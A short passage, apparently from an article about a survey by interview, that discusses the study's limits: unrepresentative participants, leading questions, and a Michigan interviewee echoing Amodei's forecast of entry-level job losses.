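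The interviews also have weaknesses. People willing to record an interview about AI may not be typical, and the questions also covered jobs, war and particular companies, which could have prompted some of these worries. People also don't always know where their opinions come from. A 79-year-old woman in Michigan worried about AI wiping out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", which is almost word for word Amodei's forecast. She may have read it in the news, or Slingshot's question may have included it.
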